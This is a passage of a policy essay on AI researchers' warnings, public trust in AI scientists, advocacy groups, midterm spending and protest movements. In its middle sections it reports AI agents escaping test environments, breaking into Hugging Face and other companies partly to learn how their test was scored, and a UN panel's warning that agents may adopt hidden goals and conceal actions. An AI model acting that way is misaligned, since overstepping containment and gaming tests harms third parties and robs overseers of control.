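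Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes every signer he knows is sincere. Jacob Coxon gave stronger evidence of sincerity by resigning from Anthropic in September. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), adding that executives and senior researchers, if anything, soften what they say to the press. In a series of interviews about AI risk, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

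Sincere people can favor rules that happen to benefit their employers, so it makes more sense to examine each proposal than to guess at motives. A licensing system that only rich companies could afford would deserve Andreessen's suspicion. A registry of security failures would mostly embarrass the companies that have them, and so far those have been large companies.

The companies' interests also conflict with each other. Shortly before the July letter, several AI companies signed a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on such models, but it wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations," in which developers train a model on answers from someone else's model. That policy would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it also made the world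 safer.

Amodei's defenders can answer the charge of dishonesty by pointing to competition. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A laboratory in this position can keep racing and still honestly ask the government to slow everyone down.

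But the numbers apply only if winning the race is worthwhile. A laboratory that expects racing to end in disaster should score winning much lower than 4, and might then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also look like the cartel that Andreessen described, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, acknowledged that it would raise antitrust issues.

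### Can anyone demonstrate the danger?

Until 2026, the signers warned mostly about things that had not happened. In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

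Other companies then reported failures of their own. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. The break-ins happened after a testing partner's environment was accidentally left connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

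LeCun did not sign the October letter and attributes the incidents to engineering failures, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. The signers partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices." But poor security doesn't explain why the agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack.

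The break-ins are good evidence that leading developers could not reliably contain the models they already had, which is roughly what the October letter claimed. They are poor evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, just as the Idaho reactor tests of 1970 were poor evidence that the worst would happen with nuclear reactors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says the damage from the break-ins appears to have been limited.

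The October letter has the strongest scientific basis of the main statements because its signers asked for safeguards against something that had already happened, in a field where many of them were experts. The statements on extinction and superintelligence concern a much larger danger, but their signers have to rely on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

### Attention and policy

The statements have succeeded in attracting attention. Guterres responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk within two weeks and proposed steps toward global governance of AI. In November 2026, a congresswoman asked how many more "engineers and scientists" at the leading companies would have to warn the public before Congress regulated them, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). She cited them to gain credibility, since a politician's own opinion about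 superintelligence would persuade few people.

A single resignation may get as much attention as a statement with many signatures. Coxon had given up a job, which most signers have not, and his post denying that the warnings were marketing had 24.1 million views within about two days. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that the discussion that week reached many people outside the field.

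In the October poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The statements may have contributed to these views, but so may the break-ins and people's worries about losing their jobs.

Effects on policy are harder to find. The United States still had no federal law specifically governing these models when the October letter came out, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety in September, but it had no means of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, responded to the October letter by saying the EU's AI Act was already sufficient. A Russian news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), says Canada's AI minister was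 discussing an international council on technological stability, but describes this as happening in parallel with the letter, not because of it.

The companies have moved further. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that Amodei had published proposals for AI legislation and that OpenAI had agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. OpenAI had also released figures on how well its models predict text and suggested using them to measure the pace of progress. These are the kind of tools the July signers asked for. But OpenAI had helped write that request, and it had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only a week earlier, so it might well have done the same things without the letter.

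## Can AI researchers' organizations keep broad trust while working with activists?

Many of the AI researchers who sign statements also work through standing organizations, which can follow up on a warning for years. These organizations start at a disadvantage because Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists or scientists in general. They also have an advantage, since liberals and conservatives differ much less in their trust of AI scientists than in their trust of climate scientists. The 2026 midterm elections have made the partisan gap over AI scientists more likely to widen.

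### Assessment, dialogue and advocacy

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to an IPCC assessment. World leaders at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of the evidence. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback, and Yoshua Bengio's team of writers decides what to publish. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI review drafts.

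The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Douglas's pathologists faced the same kind of choice between errors, and the report leaves this one to governments.

Despite this restraint, the United States, which supported the first edition, published in January 2025, is not among the countries that nominated panel members for the second. The Trump administration's general policy seems a more likely reason than anything in the report. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." A month later, a federal standards agency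 told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from a list of expected skills.

Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which has been more outspoken. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel warned in its September 2026 report that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. One panel member, Qinghua Lu, offered advice, though it was general enough for most governments to accept: "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones."

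The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the field's main Track II talks. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, among the participants. The first meeting was in England in 2023, followed by meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024. A Chinese institute partnered in the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The host, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

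The Pugwash organizers looked for Western scientists from both the left and the right. The Safe AI Forum starts from a narrower position. Its *Our mission* commits it to coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks," so a scientist who doubts that such risks exist has little reason to attend its meetings. Its participants are also less private than Pugwash's were and publish what they agree on. In Venice they asked governments to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and encourage research on independently verifying safety claims (AGORA, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

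In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and opened a channel for communicating about incidents, which resembles the emergency preparation the scientists had asked for. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the channel to the Cold War "red phone" between Washington and Moscow. The resemblance does not prove that the scientists influenced the agreement, because both governments had a more immediate reason to talk after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia's prime minister also disclosed that month that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of his government's agencies in June. The scientists' dialogues have brought Chinese and Western scientists together, but it is much less clear that they changed anyone's mind or that their ideas reached a leader.

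The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI are nonprofit issue advocates that depend on donations, and their leaders decide what they ask for. MIRI's demand, a halt, goes furthest. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would "go catastrophically wrong." The other two groups' best evidence of influence is the statements they organized, which drew a lot of attention but led to little change in the law.

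The older nuclear groups play a smaller part. The Federation of American Scientists includes AI in its policy work, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* considers AI when it sets the Doomsday Clock, while the Union of Concerned Scientists and Pugwash are still known mainly for other issues. These groups have decades of experience with governments. But while the federation could claim in 1945 to represent the people who built the bomb, none of these groups can claim to represent the people who build AI.

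### Does anyone speak for AI researchers?

None of these bodies can speak for AI researchers as a profession, because AI researchers do not elect their leaders or vote on their positions. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI may come closest. Stuart Russell presented it at a 2026 summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the association's second annual conference. That is about 4 percent as many people as AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. People who travel to a conference on safe AI are also probably more worried about AI than those who don't.

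A representative organization would have to let its members vote and publish how they split, as the Federation of American Scientists did when its sponsors disagreed about the SALT treaty in 1979. Since AI researchers' estimates of the danger vary widely, the winning position would probably be milder than most activists want. But opponents would find it hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few alarmists if a known majority had voted for it.

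For now, a few people fill many of the roles. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, takes part in the dialogues and signed the October letter on cyberattacks. Hinton, Yao and Zhang take part in the dialogues and are senior advisers to the safety report, as is Russell. Someone who dislikes Bengio's petitions may discount his report too, even though it makes no recommendations. The report's best protection is the range of people who worked on it. Its senior advisers also include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology.

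### How much do Americans trust AI scientists?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has some of the best data on this. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of American adults to respond to 13 statements about science and scientists on a five-point scale. The surveys covered climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and both AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people). Higher scores are more favorable in every row except the last.

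| Item | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Benefit the country | 3.50 | 3.87 | 3.37 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives on the overall score | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. They rate AI scientists about a quarter of a point lower than scientists in general on competence, but more than half a point lower on trustworthiness. A petition signed by many Nobel laureates mostly demonstrates competence, which the public largely accepts already.

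Political ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in people's overall ratings of climate science but only 2 percent for AI science. It also predicted support for federal funding of climate research but not of AI research. Conservatives therefore seem about as open as liberals to what AI scientists say, although neither group is very trusting.

The survey doesn't measure how people feel about the scientists who warn about AI. "AI scientists" could mean engineers at OpenAI or professors who criticize them, and a person who is afraid of AI might rate the engineers poorly but trust the professors. The latest responses also predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026. The small gap may mean only that the parties had not yet told their voters what to think.

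The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults about AI in October 2025, and 48.6 percent considered it very or extremely risky for society. The researchers found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that the parties differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. An organization that relies heavily on scientists' authority could therefore bring that partisan disagreement into the debate over AI.

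### Parties and money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees spent heavily in the midterm elections to influence AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, gets part of its money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, gets money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided.

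Leading the Future's better record means little, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of those in competitive races lost. Public First also lost one of its biggest fights, a Democratic primary in June in which it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

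Neither network deserves much credit for the larger result, a Democratic victory in which many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans.

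Some Democrats and their allies now use scientists' warnings to support a partisan program. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who generally votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until the government had safety regulations. After the election, Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and called on "the new Democratic majority" to act, according to Common Dreams. In the same statement, he asked for a national moratorium on data centers and an end to "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs." A Republican who had never thought about superintelligence could easily conclude from this that restricting it was a Democratic cause.

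However, the parties are not fully divided. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on AI and nuclear risks. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the backlash against the industry's committees as bipartisan.

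President Trump has resisted most regulation. He has signed orders to limit state AI laws, and he told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. But his administration arranged for intelligence agencies to examine new models before release if the developers agree. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also suggests some willingness to work with other countries. A researchers' organization has a reasonable chance of being heard by this administration if it asks for incident reporting, but probably not if it asks for an international regulator.

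Voters had hardly divided along party lines over AI by October 2026, when a poll found concern about the speed of its development in both parties. That may change, because the partisan gap among voters over climate science came to mirror a division among politicians.

Anthropic's funding of Public First could also damage trust in researchers who take none of the money. If a professor agrees with the group that rules should be stricter, opponents can accuse him of helping one AI company against another. The public already doubts AI scientists' integrity, so people could easily believe the accusation.

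### Protesters and company researchers

Pause AI is probably the best-known AI protest group. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people came to the British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In February 2026, more than 300 marched past several companies' offices to demand that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause.

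Pause AI UK grew suddenly in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying both companies were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous behavior in its models, publicly agreed that the staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Tens of thousands of people signed up with Pause AI UK within days. Signing up is easy, though, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of people at the group's march in November.

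Company researchers have therefore done more for the group's recruitment than its own protests had in three years, mostly by describing what they and their colleagues believe. They can do this without endorsing a pause.

However, the numbers seem to have changed by the time protesters used them. At a protest outside Downing Street that month, campaigners cited an Anthropic researcher's estimate, apparently Hubinger's. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports it as a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction *within a decade*, while Foot's account of the same protest refers to a 10 percent chance *by the end of the decade*. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Pause AI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that even 10 percent was "somewhat optimistic" unless development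 pauses. A researcher could correct the date without denying that the risk is far too high, much as Myles Allen corrected "12 years" and still supported the school strikes.

Some researchers endorse the activists' main demand. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants companies to "immediately stop training new frontier models" while governments negotiate with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a nonprofit AI safety startup, responded to the November march by supporting a temporary global pause.

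Others share the alarm without making the same demand. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and asked the industry for "meaningfully different actions." Fithian complained that Wang neither specified those actions nor offered to slow down his own laboratory. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the premise, writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI.

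Researchers' jobs explain some of their distance from activists. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers without giving a good explanation, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #190*. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with speaking out, but without a good explanation, colleagues may be more careful about what they say. Employees do have some power, though. Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of OpenAI's employees objected.

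Honest disagreement also explains some of it. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent may want outside testing and incident reports but consider a moratorium excessive.

Stop AI, a smaller American group, has used more forceful tactics, including blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where police arrested several members. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. Prominent AI researchers have mostly kept away from these tactics. In one experiment, readers trusted environmental scientists less if they had been arrested. This suggests that keeping away is prudent, though readers might react differently to an engineer who blocks the door of a company he used to work for.

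The British campaign Pull The Plug called a march for December 5, 2026, over misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment. Its announcement, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, student and trade union groups and does not mention extinction.

### One coalition or separate organizations?

The best argument for a single broad coalition is that researchers are few and legislators fear voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. Even Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that anyone serious about regulation needs a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

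The history of missile defense supports this argument, because suburban residents' objections helped scientists get a hearing in Congress. People who oppose a data center near their homes could help AI researchers in the same way, even if these residents care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence.

But the groups in such a coalition would disagree about both the problem and the remedy. A local ban on data centers would not contain a model that a company has already trained. A union worried about jobs may accept a deal that doesn't restrict the most dangerous research. Researchers would also find it harder to correct an ally's numbers if their organization's name was on the same leaflet. And a coalition with climate and anti-racist blocs but no conservative ones would look left-wing to conservatives, who for now are nearly as open to AI scientists as liberals are. The Future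 of Life Institute has tried to avoid this problem by recruiting churches along with unions and progressive groups.

Assessment and dialogue seem better handled by organizations separate from those that campaign. Governments would be less likely to nominate experts to a report whose publisher also organized marches, and Chinese scientists would find it very hard to attend a forum that campaigned for American candidates. The separation would work better if fewer people held roles in several of these organizations at once. When Hinton and Russell have already signed a petition, adding Bengio's signature probably hurts the report he chairs more than it helps the petition.

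Advocacy groups have less reason to keep their distance from activists. They can support a particular demand, such as a registry of security failures, alongside Pause AI or a trade union without adopting the rest of its program. They should be more careful about AI companies. If Americans distrust AI scientists mainly because they associate them with the industry, refusing company money would improve researchers' credibility more than avoiding protesters would. The Annenberg survey can't show whether that is the main reason. An experiment could test it by attributing the same warning to a company employee, an independent professor, or a professor speaking at a Pause AI rally, and asking Republican and Democratic readers how much they trust the speaker.
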